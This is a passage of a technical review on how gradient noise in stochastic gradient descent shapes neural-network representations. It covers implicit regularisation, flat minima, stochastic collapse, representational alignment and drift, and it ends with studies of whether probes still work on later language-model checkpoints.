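Researchers also add noise to gradients deliberately. The main variants differ in where the noise points and in whether it disappears once the network fits every training example exactly:

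| Source of noise | Directions affected | At an exact fit |
|---|---|---|
| Batch sampling | Those in which examples' gradients differ | Disappears |
| Gaussian noise on the gradient | All equally | Remains |
| Randomised labels | Mostly those of high curvature | Remains |
| Differential privacy | All equally | Remains |
| Random masking of gradients | Blocks of weights belonging to single neurons | Disappears |

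Neelakantan and colleagues (2015) added Gaussian noise to the gradient, reduced it during training, and reported that this made very deep networks easier to train. Easier training does not show that the networks learned different features. In their review of earlier theory, Chen and colleagues cite a result that noise which varies with the weights favours minima where the noise is weaker, while Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions does not.

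Label noise changes the correct answers at random during training. Suppose the two-unit network fits both examples exactly, and each step shifts the correct answer up or down by δ. The gradient for the output weights is plus or minus δ times the activations, and its covariance is $\delta^2H$. The noise is therefore strongest in the directions of greatest curvature and zero in flat directions. According to Chen and colleagues' review, theorists have proved that such noise lowers the total curvature of the solution, and that in some simple models it acts like an L1 penalty, which favours sparse weights. These proofs are the best theoretical evidence that any of these variants affects what a network encodes, but they cover weights in simplified settings, not the features of large networks.

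Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any single training example. The standard method shortens each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. The noise can easily be larger than the gradient. For example, in a network with 10 million weights, with batches of 1,000, a maximum length of 1, and noise of standard deviation 1 on each weight's sum, the average gradient has a length of at most 1, while the noise on that average has a length of about 3.2. The limit on each example's influence suggests that features supported by only a few examples should be especially hard to learn, though this inference is not based on measurements of representations.

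Random gradient masking resembles dropout but applies only to the backward pass, where it sets each neuron's gradient to zero with a fixed probability. Zaitseva, Tomilov and Gusarova (2025) tested it in *Game-Theoretic Gradient Control for Robust Neural Network Training*. Because the mask never changes the output or the loss, it does not penalize signals that depend on one unit, as dropout does, so there is no comparable reason to expect redundancy.

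Zaitseva and colleagues tested gradient masking on ten tabular datasets, where it sometimes improved accuracy and robustness to noisy inputs and sometimes reduced them. The clearest gains came on regression tasks when they masked 10% of the gradients and also added noise to the correct answers, so masking alone may not be responsible. Using a simplified game theory model with neurons as the players, they argue that masking helps neurons learn features that combine well with one another. This argument is not a test of what the trained networks encode.

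### What a falling learning rate changes

Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end. In the one-weight example with $B=4$, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the variance from 0.0132 to 0.0013, so the typical distance from the optimum falls from 0.11 to 0.035. The gradient noise still has a variance of 1/4, but each step multiplies it by a smaller learning rate. The weight becomes an average over more batches, whose random errors partly cancel.

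At a learning rate of 0.01, the excess variance takes about 34 steps to halve. If training stopped at a learning rate of 0.1, or the rate dropped straight from 0.1 to zero, the weight would stay where the last step left it, and the variance across runs would still be 0.0132.

The gradient noise scale, which is the variance of the noise divided by the average squared gradient, moves in the opposite direction. It rises from 76 at a learning rate of 0.1 to 796 at 0.01 because the weight stays closer to the optimum, where the gradient is small. McCandlish and colleagues saw the same effect in an image classifier and a language model. When they temporarily cut $\eta/B$ by a factor of 16, the simplified noise scale rose about 16-fold, and it returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. A rising noise scale late in training therefore doesn't mean the weights are fluctuating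 more.

Many recent language models keep the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lower it only at the end. Zhou and colleagues name DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen as examples. Checkpoints from the constant phase therefore contain more random displacement than the finished model, which matters to anyone using them to study how representations develop. In the one-weight example, two checkpoints far apart in training typically differ by 0.16 at a learning rate of 0.1 and by 0.05 at 0.01, although the model is learning nothing in either phase. These figures depend on the loss pulling the weight back towards one optimum. In directions where the loss is flat, a lower learning rate slows any random movement but does not keep it within a fixed range.

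## Which solutions gradient noise favours

Many settings of the weights usually fit the training data equally well. For example, a network with one hidden unit and no activation function outputs $vwx$, where $w$ is the incoming weight and $v$ the outgoing one. If the best possible prediction is $x$, any pair with $vw=1$ achieves it, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25). These networks compute the same function but have hidden activations of different sizes. Their training loss is identical, but gradient noise can move the weights towards some of these solutions rather than others.

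### A penalty on the size of batch gradients

Even without noise, gradient descent does not quite follow the slope of the loss, because it computes the gradient at the start of a step and uses it for the whole step while the slope changes. For the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one step multiplies the weight by 0.9. Following the slope continuously for the same time would multiply it by 0.905. Continuously following the slope of a slightly steeper loss, $\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac{0.1}{4}\theta^2$, would multiply it by 0.9003, which is closer to the actual step.

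The added term is the learning rate, divided by four, times the squared gradient. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) introduced this penalty for training on all the data at once. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended it to random batches. Each batch's gradient depends on where the earlier batches have moved the weights. Averaged over all orders of the batches, one pass through the data approximately follows the slope of

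$$\tilde L(\theta)=L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|g_B(\theta)\|^2 .$$

The expected squared gradient is the squared gradient over all the data plus the variance of the gradient noise. In the two-unit network from the first section, the two examples' gradients for the output weights were (3, 1) and (−1, −2), with squared lengths of 10 and 5. The average is 7.5, of which 1.25 comes from the full gradient and 6.25 from the noise. Near a minimum, the full gradient vanishes and only the noise remains. For small batches, the noise's strength is proportional to η/*B*.

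This penalty favours some solutions with $vw=1$ over others. Suppose $x$ is +1 or −1, and the correct answers contain unpredictable noise with variance 1. The expected squared gradient for a single example is then $w^2+v^2$. That is 2 for the weights (1, 1), 4.25 for (2, 0.5) and about 16 for (4, 0.25), so SGD should move slowly towards equal weights.

If the network can fit every example exactly, however, all gradients and the penalty are zero at every solution with $vw=1$. The penalty then affects only the path training takes, and so which solution training reaches first.

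When Smith and colleagues added the penalty to the loss explicitly, training at a small learning rate reached the same test accuracy as training at a larger one. However, their derivation describes only the average over batch orders, not any single run, and it assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches per pass is small, which they call an extreme approximation. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) analysed sequences of several steps and found a further term that depends on the order of the batches and favours weights at which a batch's gradient points the same way as the gradients of earlier batches.

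### Flat minima and the dispute about them

In the example, the penalty also favours flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away. The total curvature of the loss is $w^2+v^2$, which equals the expected squared gradient. More generally, gradient noise is often strongest where the loss curves most, so penalising the noise can amount to penalising curvature.

Researchers have used this to explain why networks trained with SGD do well on new data. The explanation depends on two claims, which *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) states separately. One is that flat minima generalise better, for example because their weights need less precision and so describe a simpler solution. The other is that gradient descent tends to find minima that occupy a large volume of weight space, and that these minima are flat.

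The example shows a problem with the first claim. The weights (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) compute the same function and so generalise equally well, but the second pair has eight times the curvature. Dinh and colleagues proved in 2017 that rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp in this way. Researchers responded with measures of sharpness that such rescaling does not affect, and again found that flatter networks generalised better.

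Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, used two of these measures on image classifiers and reached a different conclusion. Networks trained with weight decay, altered copies of the images or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) often ended in sharper minima than networks trained without them. They also often had better accuracy, and their predictions agreed more from run to run. The SAM result counts especially against the first claim, because SAM is designed to find flat minima. Among networks trained without these methods, however, flatter ones did generalise better. The researchers argue that sharpness partly reflects how complicated a function the network has learned, so comparing sharpness across training methods can be misleading.

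Theory does not guarantee that flat minima generalise well either. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that flat minima and the solutions SAM finds can generalise poorly even in stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss is bowl-shaped and the data are random.

The second claim also fails in some cases. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025) solved the modified objective for two-layer linear networks. If the unpredictable noise is equally strong in every output, the objective's minimum is the flattest solution. If not, the minimum can be much sharper. For a network that has to copy two independent inputs of equal variance to two outputs with noise variances of 1 and 0.01, their formula gives a total curvature about 2.3 times that of the flattest solution. The penalty depends on the noise, so it leads to flatness only when the noise and the curvature have a similar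 structure.

Flatness is a weak guide to which representation a network learns. The size of the gradient noise is a better guide, and near some special weight settings the noise has a much stronger effect than a small penalty would.

### Weights that SGD cannot leave

Chen and colleagues define an invariant set as a set of weight settings that SGD never leaves once it has entered, whatever the learning rate, batch size or choice of batches. They study two kinds:

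- **A vanished neuron.** The neuron's bias, incoming weights and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function gives zero for a total of zero. The neuron's activation is zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient. Its outgoing weights are zero, so its incoming weights and bias get none either.
- **Two identical neurons.** Two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. Every batch gives both neurons the same gradient, so they stay identical.

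A hidden layer of 100 neurons has 100 sets of parameter values in which a given neuron has vanished, and 4,950 in which a given pair of neurons is identical. In both cases, the network behaves like a smaller one. Dropout would separate identical neurons, because it gives each its own random mask, but it would not restore a vanished one.

SGD can also move towards an invariant set from outside, even when the average gradient points away from it. Suppose a weight starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by 1.6 or 0.6 with equal chance. The average factor is 1.1, so the average weight over many runs grows to about 13,800 after 100 steps. But a typical run has about 50 steps of each kind, and each pair multiplies the weight by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. The weight in such a run is therefore about 0.13 after 100 steps and about a billionth after 1,000. A few runs with unusually many large factors account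 for the growing average.

With factors of 1.5 and 0.7, the average is still 1.1, but the product is 1.05, so a typical weight grows to about 11 after 100 steps. The drift is the same in both cases, but only the stronger noise makes the weight shrink.

SGD produces such factors near zero, where the gradient for each example is roughly a curvature $h_i$ times the weight, so that a step multiplies the weight by $1-\eta h_i$. At a learning rate of 0.1, curvatures of −6 and +4 give factors of 1.6 and 0.6. For a single weight, Chen and colleagues' condition for attraction to zero becomes

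$$\bar h+\frac{\eta}{2B}\,\mathrm{Var}(h)>0,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average curvature. A negative average means that the full gradient pushes the weight away from zero, and the second term is the effect of the noise:

| Factors | Average curvature | Noise term | Sum | Typical weight after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 0.6 | −1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 and 0.7 | −1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | 11 |

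The condition comes from the continuous approximation to SGD, but it is correct here. With many weights, Chen and colleagues' condition is sufficient for attraction but not necessary.

Attraction to zero can therefore pull a weight away from the minima of its loss. Chen and colleagues simulated a weight whose loss has two equally good minima, one positive and one negative, with a local maximum at zero. With weak noise, each run settled around the minimum on the side where it started. When the noise exceeded a sharp threshold, every run ended at zero, despite the higher loss there. They call this effect stochastic collapse.

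Features with little support in the data should collapse first. Chen and colleagues found that a simplified two-layer linear network never learns a direction whose signal is weaker than half the learning rate times the noise variance. When the learning rate falls, some of these directions can start to grow again. A direction that has collapsed further takes longer to recover, so a long phase at a high learning rate can keep weak directions suppressed after it ends.

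### Collapse in trained image networks

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in the convolutional image classifiers VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-100. They counted neurons as vanished if their weights were below 10% of the largest in the layer, and as identical if their weights differed by less than 10% of their size. Several layers contained large groups of nearly identical neurons. The fraction of distinct neurons fell especially sharply where VGG-16 doubles its layer width from 256 to 512, which suggests that collapse offset some of the added capacity.

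Higher learning rates generally left fewer distinct neurons. A longer initial phase at a high learning rate had the same effect. It also improved test accuracy after the rate dropped, even though accuracy had already stopped rising during the initial phase.

Weight decay could also be a cause, since all these networks used it. It shrinks unused weights and the differences between neurons, and does so faster at higher learning rates. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, identify weight decay as a separate reason for networks to reach such states. Another experiment is more informative because it kept the learning rate fixed and randomly changed some training labels at each step. Networks trained with more label noise ended up with fewer distinct neurons. But wrong labels also weaken the signal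 that keeps neurons apart, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of gradient noise either.

Varying the batch size is the most direct test, since smaller batches should strengthen collapse, but in the image networks the effect was irregular. Chen and colleagues suggest that randomly altering the images and using every example once per pass complicate the comparison. They also replaced ReLU with GELU, a smoother activation function, because ReLU's rescaling symmetry would have made collapse harder to identify. The experiments show that trained networks can contain many duplicate neurons, but how much of this duplication comes from batch noise is uncertain.

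### Entropic forces

The gradient penalty also acts on weights far from any invariant set. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang call its effect an entropic force, by analogy with forces in physics that come from random motion rather than energy. They show that the penalty breaks continuous symmetries that change the overall size of the weights. For example, rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the original loss unchanged but changes the modified objective.

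Unit 1 of the two-unit network, for instance, has incoming weights (1, 1), an outgoing weight of 1, and activations of 3 and 1 on the two examples. If unpredictable errors with variance 1 remain on both examples, the expected squared gradient is 3 for the incoming weights and 5 for the outgoing weight. Multiplying the incoming weights by 0.88 and dividing the outgoing weight by 0.88 makes both expected squared gradients about 3.9, which minimises their sum. Weight decay would give a factor of 0.84, because it balances the sizes of the weights instead of their gradients.

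Without weight decay, this balance between incoming and outgoing gradients holds for every ReLU neuron at any minimum of the modified objective. Ziyin and colleagues found that, in small trained networks, the imbalance fell as the gradient penalty fell but had no clear relation to the training loss.

Balancing the gradients makes distances between representations more reproducible. As the first section showed, rescaling a ReLU unit changes these distances without affecting the output. If SGD determines the scale, two runs that would otherwise differ only in scale should end up with the same distances.

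### The alignment theorem

The platonic representation hypothesis is that different models trained on related data learn increasingly similar representations. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) prove that the penalty leads to a strong form of this similarity in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. At the minimum of the modified objective, every hidden layer of one network has the same representation as every hidden layer of another, up to rotation and a change of overall scale.

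The two networks can have different widths, depths and initial weights. They can receive different versions of the same data, as long as an invertible linear map turns one version into the other. Each network can also be placed between fixed, invertible linear layers that represent the rest of a larger model.

Most solutions that minimise the ordinary loss do not have this property, because an invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between any two layers without changing the output. Suppose the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with variance 1, and the correct answers are $4x_1$ and $x_2$, each with added noise of variance 1. These three networks fit equally well:

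| Hidden layer | Output weights | Expected squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $(x_1, x_2)$ | 4 and 1 | 38 |
| $(2x_1, x_2)$ | 2 and 1 | 20 |
| $(4x_1, x_2)$ | 1 and 1 | 38 |

The first network has large output weights, which make the gradients for the first layer large. The third has large hidden activations, which make the gradients for the output weights large. The second has the smallest total that any solution can reach.

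The general proof follows the same logic. It keeps the overall map from input to output fixed and varies the matrix between two neighbouring layers. The penalty has one part that grows and another that shrinks as this matrix stretches the representation. At the minimum, the gradients of the two layers must balance in every direction and not just in total. If the remaining errors are independent of the inputs, this condition and the fixed overall map determine the representation, leaving only a rotation $R$ free. In the example, the representation is

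$$h(x)=R\begin{pmatrix}2x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Training without noise gives a different result. In Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoder, for example, runs disagreed on distances. Ziyin and Chuang explain that when training follows the slope of the loss continuously, certain differences between neighbouring weight matrices never change, so they preserve information about the initial weights. SGD slowly removes this information.

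### Where the theorem stops holding

The proof concerns the minimum of the modified objective, in the limit where the learning rate approaches zero but training still lasts long enough for the penalty to act. It does not show that SGD always gets there. It also depends on several conditions:

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The network is linear | The proof no longer applies, because inserting a matrix and its inverse changes the function |
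| Training reaches a global minimum | At a saddle point, the network lacks some directions, so alignment is only partial |
| The remaining errors are independent of the input | The balance condition no longer gives the same representation for all networks |
| Some unpredictable noise remains | With an exact fit, the penalty is zero and chooses nothing |
| There is no weight decay | The representation can depend on how the data enter the network |
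| The aligned solution is flat enough | SGD becomes unstable before reaching it |

The condition on weight decay is compatible with the earlier finding by Shi and colleagues that weight decay helps runs agree. With small weight decay instead of gradient noise, the network in the last example also learns $(2x_1, x_2)$, and so does every other run on the same inputs. If a second network receives $4x_1$ instead of $x_1$, weight decay leads it to $(4x_1, x_2)$, whereas gradient noise leads it to a multiple of $(2x_1, x_2)$. Weight decay can therefore make runs with the same set-up agree, but the stronger theorem also covers networks with different set-ups.

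In theory, changing the correct answers also breaks alignment, even if an invertible map relates the two sets of answers. Ziyin and Chuang note that no experiment has yet confirmed this. Alignment fails too if each network's data contain relevant information missing from the other's.

### Evidence from networks with activation functions

Ziyin and colleagues trained two six-layer networks on MNIST and transformed the second network's images with a random matrix. They compared the networks by the similarities each assigned to pairs of test images. They report perfect alignment between every pair of layers, both in linear networks and networks with tanh, a smooth activation function.

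The tanh result goes beyond the theorem, but it is not a clean test of the mechanism. Tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so these networks may have behaved much like linear ones. The experiment also ran Adam for only five passes at a learning rate of 0.0001. A penalty proportional to the learning rate may be too weak to have much effect in that time, so other causes may have contributed.

Experiments with two-layer ReLU networks tested the theory's predictions more directly. Large weight decay removed the alignment, as the theory predicts. Batch size made little difference, which is also consistent with the theory, because batch size changes the strength of the penalty but not which solution minimises it. During training, alignment rose as the gradient penalty fell and was less closely related to the loss. The networks learned artificial data generated by another small network, so the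 results may not apply to ordinary tasks.

Evidence from larger models is weaker. Ziyin and colleagues compared vision transformers of different sizes that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The models' representations were positively but imperfectly aligned, especially in later layers. This is consistent with entropic forces, but the models may also have learned the same useful features for other reasons. Ziyin and Chuang cite a typical score of about 0.2 for real models on CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, whereas the theorem predicts 1. Real models violate some of the theorem's conditions, which may explain the gap, but the theory does not yet predict its size.

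### Same distances, different neurons

Even perfect alignment does not make individual neurons match. In the last worked example, one run could learn the hidden layer $(2x_1, x_2)$, with one neuron for each input. Another could learn the same layer rotated by 45 degrees:

$$(1.41x_1+0.71x_2,\;\;1.41x_1-0.71x_2).$$

The two networks have the same distances between inputs and the same gradient penalty. But each neuron in the second network responds to both inputs, so a description of the first network's neurons would be wrong for the second. A feature direction found in one network would have to be rotated before it could be used in the other.

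Activation functions usually remove this freedom to rotate, but neurons can still swap places. Ziyin and colleagues proved that the penalty preserves such discrete symmetries as long as all weights have the same learning rate. Every ordering of the neurons then has the same loss and penalty, so gradient noise does not favour any of them. Adam does not meet this condition because it adjusts the learning rate separately for each weight. According to the same analysis, Adam can also break the symmetry under rotation, which fits the earlier suggestion that it helps to make neuron axes special in language models.

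### When noise makes runs more alike

Gradient noise can make separate runs more alike by removing differences that do not affect the loss. The gradient penalty supports this for the scale of individual neurons, as does the alignment theorem for distances in linear networks. Stochastic collapse could also make runs more alike by removing weak features that only some runs would otherwise learn. Chen and colleagues did not test this, because they counted distinct neurons within each network and did not compare what different runs had learned.

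The same noise also makes runs less alike, because each run draws different batches. In the one-weight model of the previous section, two runs that start from the same weight end at different ones, although the loss pulls both back towards one optimum. When different solutions have the same loss and penalty, as with rotations of a linear layer, nothing pulls the runs back together, and a representation can keep changing after the loss has stopped falling.

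## Drift of representations while performance stays constant

The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience, where it describes how individual neurons can gradually change what they respond to while an animal's behaviour and surroundings stay the same. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, applies the term to any long-term change in internal representations after the loss or behaviour has reached a steady state.

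*Learning continually with representational drift*, a review by van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), adds that the changes must accumulate and not revert. This definition excludes learning and forgetting, which change performance, and fluctuation around a fixed point. The one-weight model from the section on gradient noise only fluctuates. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 4, its weight typically differs by 0.16 between two distant checkpoints, whether they are a thousand or a million steps apart. If nothing pulled the weight back, the same noise would move it by about 1.6 in a thousand steps and 50 in a million. Identifying drift therefore requires more than two snapshots, to show whether the difference keeps growing.

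A model with frozen weights does not drift in this sense. If a deployed model's activations shift over time, either its inputs have changed or the developer has updated it.

### A rotation that a fixed probe misses

Suppose a layer with two hidden units and no activation function stores feature 1 in the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 in the direction (0, 1). The next layer reads each feature with weights that point in the same direction. Further training then rotates the stored directions and the readout weights together. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a feature from the activations) was fitted to feature 1 before the rotation, so it still reads unit 1:

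| Rotation | Representation of feature 1 | Network's own readout of feature 1 | Old probe, feature 1 present | Old probe, feature 2 present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 30° | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In every row, the output is the same and the squared distance between the representations of the two features is 2. But at 90 degrees the probe no longer responds to feature 1 and responds to feature 2 instead, with the wrong sign.

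Whether a smaller rotation causes errors depends on which other features are present. If the probe detects feature 1 whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, it still works after a 30-degree rotation when feature 1 appears alone. When both features are present, the reading drops to 0.37 and the probe fails to detect feature 1.

Steering has a similar problem. To strengthen feature 1, an engineer might add the vector (1, 0) to the activations. After a 30-degree rotation, this raises the readout of feature 1 by 0.87 instead of 1 and lowers the readout of feature 2 by 0.5. After a 90-degree rotation, adding the same vector has no effect on feature 1.

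### Random movement among equally good solutions

Such a rotation can occur without an outside cause. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. Training continues indefinitely, with one new random example at each step. The loss includes weight decay, so stretching the hidden layer raises the loss but rotating it does not. The minimum-loss weights therefore form a continuous set, and moving within it rotates the hidden representations.

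Weight decay also sustains gradient noise, because it stops the network from fitting every example exactly. The gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the data loss only on average, so individual examples keep changing the weights.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov split the resulting movement into two parts. The first is a bounded fluctuation around the minimum-loss set, because the gradient pulls the weights back when noise pushes them off it. This fluctuation temporarily changes the lengths of the representations and the angles between them. The second is diffusion along the set, where nothing opposes the movement. This random walk rotates all the representations together.

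The diffusion is slow because the gradient has no component along the set while the weights are exactly on it. Only after a fluctuation has pushed them off does a step also carry them sideways. For random inputs with *n* independent dimensions of equal variance, learning rate η and weight decay γ, their result implies that a representation turns by an average squared angle per step of

$$\frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{8(1-\gamma)}\,(n-1)(n+2).$$

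Halving the learning rate therefore makes the drift eight times slower. With three inputs and both η and γ at 0.1, the typical rotation reaches 30 degrees after about 2 million steps. With ten inputs, a learning rate of 0.005 and weight decay of 0.04, the same rotation takes about 60 billion steps. Batch noise can thus cause drift in principle but be too weak to matter in a training run of ordinary length.

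Even when the hidden layer has more units than the network needs, the drift stays within the subspace that the representations already occupy. This drift would break a tool that reads a single direction, but not one that reads the whole subspace.

Drift is also slower for familiar inputs. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov mixed one fixed input into the random ones. Their formula predicts that its representation drifts at 46% of the rate of the others if it makes up half of the examples and the inputs have many dimensions. Recordings from the piriform cortex, a brain region that processes smells, also show slower drift for familiar odours. If language models behaved the same way, directions for rare features would be the least safe to reuse, but results from a linear network are weak evidence for that.

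### Inputs the network has learned to ignore

Pashakhanloo (2025) studied how the data affect drift in four linear networks. Two of them, an autoencoder with a narrow hidden layer and a supervised two-layer network, learned by stochastic gradient descent. The other two used Oja's rule and Similarity Matching, which are Hebbian rules that strengthen a connection when the units at both ends are active together. In all four, inputs irrelevant to the task made the representations of relevant inputs drift faster.

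For example, suppose a network trained with Oja's rule has two output units that have learned to copy the first two of three inputs and ignore the third. The input (1, 2, 0) causes no update, because the network already represents it fully. The input (0, 0, 1) causes none either, because both units output zero. But the input (1, 2, 1) changes the weights from the third input to the two units by η and 2η. These changes push the network off its set of solutions, and the representation can rotate as the network returns, as in the 2023 analysis.

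If the relevant inputs have variance 1 and the irrelevant ones a much smaller variance λ, the drift rate for both Hebbian rules is approximately

$$\frac{\eta^3\lambda^2}{8}(m-1)(n-m),$$

where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* the number of outputs. Doubling the irrelevant variance makes drift four times as fast. For 20 inputs, the product of the last two factors is 18 with two outputs, 90 with ten and 0 with twenty. A wider layer has more directions in which to rotate, but it also leaves less of the input to ignore. Pashakhanloo found the same rise and fall in networks trained on MNIST digits compressed to 20 numbers per image. The supervised network differed in that it drifted even without irrelevant inputs, because of its weight decay.

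These derivations cover linear networks, but a simulation of a non-linear network agreed with them. The network was trained to output a position on a ring from two informative inputs and six irrelevant, noisy ones, and each hidden unit came to respond to one stretch of the ring. With further training these stretches moved, while the similarities between the representations of different positions stayed the same. Stronger noise in the irrelevant inputs made the representations change faster.

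Pashakhanloo also compared this learning noise with Gaussian noise added directly to the weights, a common model of random change in synapses. Added noise pushes the weights along the solution set at once, without the detour through a fluctuation. The two kinds of drift therefore look different:

| | Noise from the training examples | Gaussian noise on the weights (variance ησ² per step) |
|---|---|---|
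| Growth with the learning rate | η³ | η |
| Direction of rotation | Faster in some directions than others | Equal in all directions |
| Effect of a wider output layer | Drift rises, then falls to zero | Drift keeps rising |

At small learning rates, even weak added noise can be the main source of drift. In *Drift to Remember*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) added noise to produce drift deliberately. In linear regression with Gaussian noise on the gradients, the loss stayed steady while the drift rate rose in proportion to the noise level.

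### Dropout and the mouse visual cortex

Dropout can also cause drift, and in one comparison it caused far more than noise from batch sampling, which produced very little on its own. In *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 until accuracy was steady, then continued training on two of the ten classes. They measured drift in the last hidden layer under batch noise alone and under five added kinds of noise: Gaussian noise on the units' inputs, Gaussian noise on the gradients, dropout of units, dropout of weights, and random scaling of each unit.

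Aitken and colleagues compared these networks with recordings from the visual cortex of mice, taken days apart while the animals watched a film or did a visual task. In the mice, activity changed most along the directions in which it already varied most, and the most active neurons tended to become less active. Dropout of units reproduced this pattern best. Because they tuned the strength of each kind of noise to fit the mouse data, the comparison tests the shape of the drift but not its size. The result makes dropout-like noise a possible cause of drift in the brain, but other mechanisms could produce a similar pattern.

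The classifier results are more useful for interpretability. With dropout, linear classifiers fitted to the layer at different times pointed 71 degrees apart on average, but an old classifier kept about 86% of the accuracy of a newly fitted one. The network's own readout turned by only 2.6 degrees in five passes through the data. Performance therefore stayed constant because the representation moved in directions that have little effect on the readout's output, whereas in the rotation example the readout turned with the representation. This needs no special coordination, since a random direction in a layer of 84 units, like this one, typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.11 with any given readout.

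In both the mice and the networks, the size of the change hardly depended on the time between measurements. A change that does not grow over time may be fluctuation around a fixed point, so some of what Aitken and colleagues measured might not count as drift under the review's stricter definition.

### A slow move towards sparser solutions

Drift can also have a direction. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, trained a network with one hidden ReLU layer to predict what an agent would see next as it moved along a corridor. They used gradient descent with Gaussian noise added to the weight updates. The loss soon levelled off, but over a much longer period more and more hidden units became inactive, and the rest responded more specifically to the agent's position.

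A loss with two weights, $L=(xy)^2$, shows why noise can cause this drift. The loss is zero wherever $y=0$, so every value of $x$ is equally good there. Suppose $x=2$ and noise moves $y$ to 0.1. The gradient is then (0.04, 0.8), so the next step mostly moves $y$ back towards 0 but also lowers $x$ slightly. If noise moves $y$ to −0.1, the gradient is (0.04, −0.8). The changes to $y$ cancel over time, but $x$ falls in both cases. At $y=0$, the curvature in the $y$ direction is $2x^2$, so lowering $x$ moves the weights towards flatter solutions. In a ReLU network, one way to reach a flatter solution is to silence a unit, because small changes to a silent unit's weights don't affect the loss.

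Ratzon and colleagues divide training into three overlapping phases:

| Phase | Performance | Overall activity, such as the share of active units | What individual units respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Directed drift | Constant | Changes | Changes |
| Undirected drift | Constant | Constant | Changes |

They ran 1,151 simulations, varying the task, activation function, learning rule and noise, and nearly all showed fast learning followed by slow directed movement. Noise in the correct answers silenced fewer units but still made the activity sparser. Under plain gradient descent without noise, nothing changed after the initial convergence. Adam made the networks sparser even without added noise, possibly because its scaling of the updates acts like noise near a minimum. This matters for language models, whose developers mostly use Adam or close relatives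 of it.

The directed phase should end once the network is as flat as it can get. Only the random walk that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov analysed then remains, so the two accounts are compatible. Ratzon and colleagues also found the directed phase in four sets of recordings from the hippocampus of mice and rats. In these, the number of active cells fell and those still active each carried more information about the animal's location. Both measures stayed constant in a fifth set, from mice that already knew their surroundings well.

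### Competing accounts of drift

Van der Veldt and colleagues' review treats random movement among equally good solutions as only one possible source of drift. Synapses in the brain also turn over without any learning signal. This turnover alone would erase what an animal has learned, so some other process has to repair the damage. Learning a new task could also disturb the representations of an old one, and continued practice might then restore performance but not the original representation. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* lists a related proposal, in which storing new memories gradually overwrites the connections behind old ones.

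The evidence conflicts on whether new tasks and environments speed up or slow down drift. The review cites work in which representations drifted faster in artificial networks when they learned additional tasks, and an experiment in which representations drifted more slowly in mice after exposure to new environments.

Researchers also disagree about whether drift is useful. *Stability through plasticity* modelled drift as random movement in weight directions that do not affect the readout, and found that this movement alone can produce benefits usually credited to learning. Van der Veldt and colleagues regard drift as a by-product of keeping old skills while learning new ones. Du and colleagues report large gains from drift when a system learns tasks one after another, with 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 19% for ordinary fine-tuning with stored copies of the network. But their system also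 groups its stored copies by task and picks the right group for each input, so the result does not show that a single drifting network forgets less.

The review also sorts continual learning methods, which train a network on new tasks while preserving its performance on old ones, by whether they permit drift. Freezing parts of the network or penalising changes to important weights suppresses drift, while replaying old examples permits it because later layers can adjust as earlier ones change. A developer who updates a model with replay could therefore preserve its scores on old tasks but make probes trained before the update unreliable.

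### Reusing probes after further training

Several studies of language models have tested whether a probe, a steering direction or an SAE still works on a later checkpoint than the one it was built for. Most compare a model before and after training meant to change its behaviour. Although this isn't drift in the strict sense, the tool may likewise stop working because the model's representations have changed.

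In the most detailed test of probes, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of a stronger model. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

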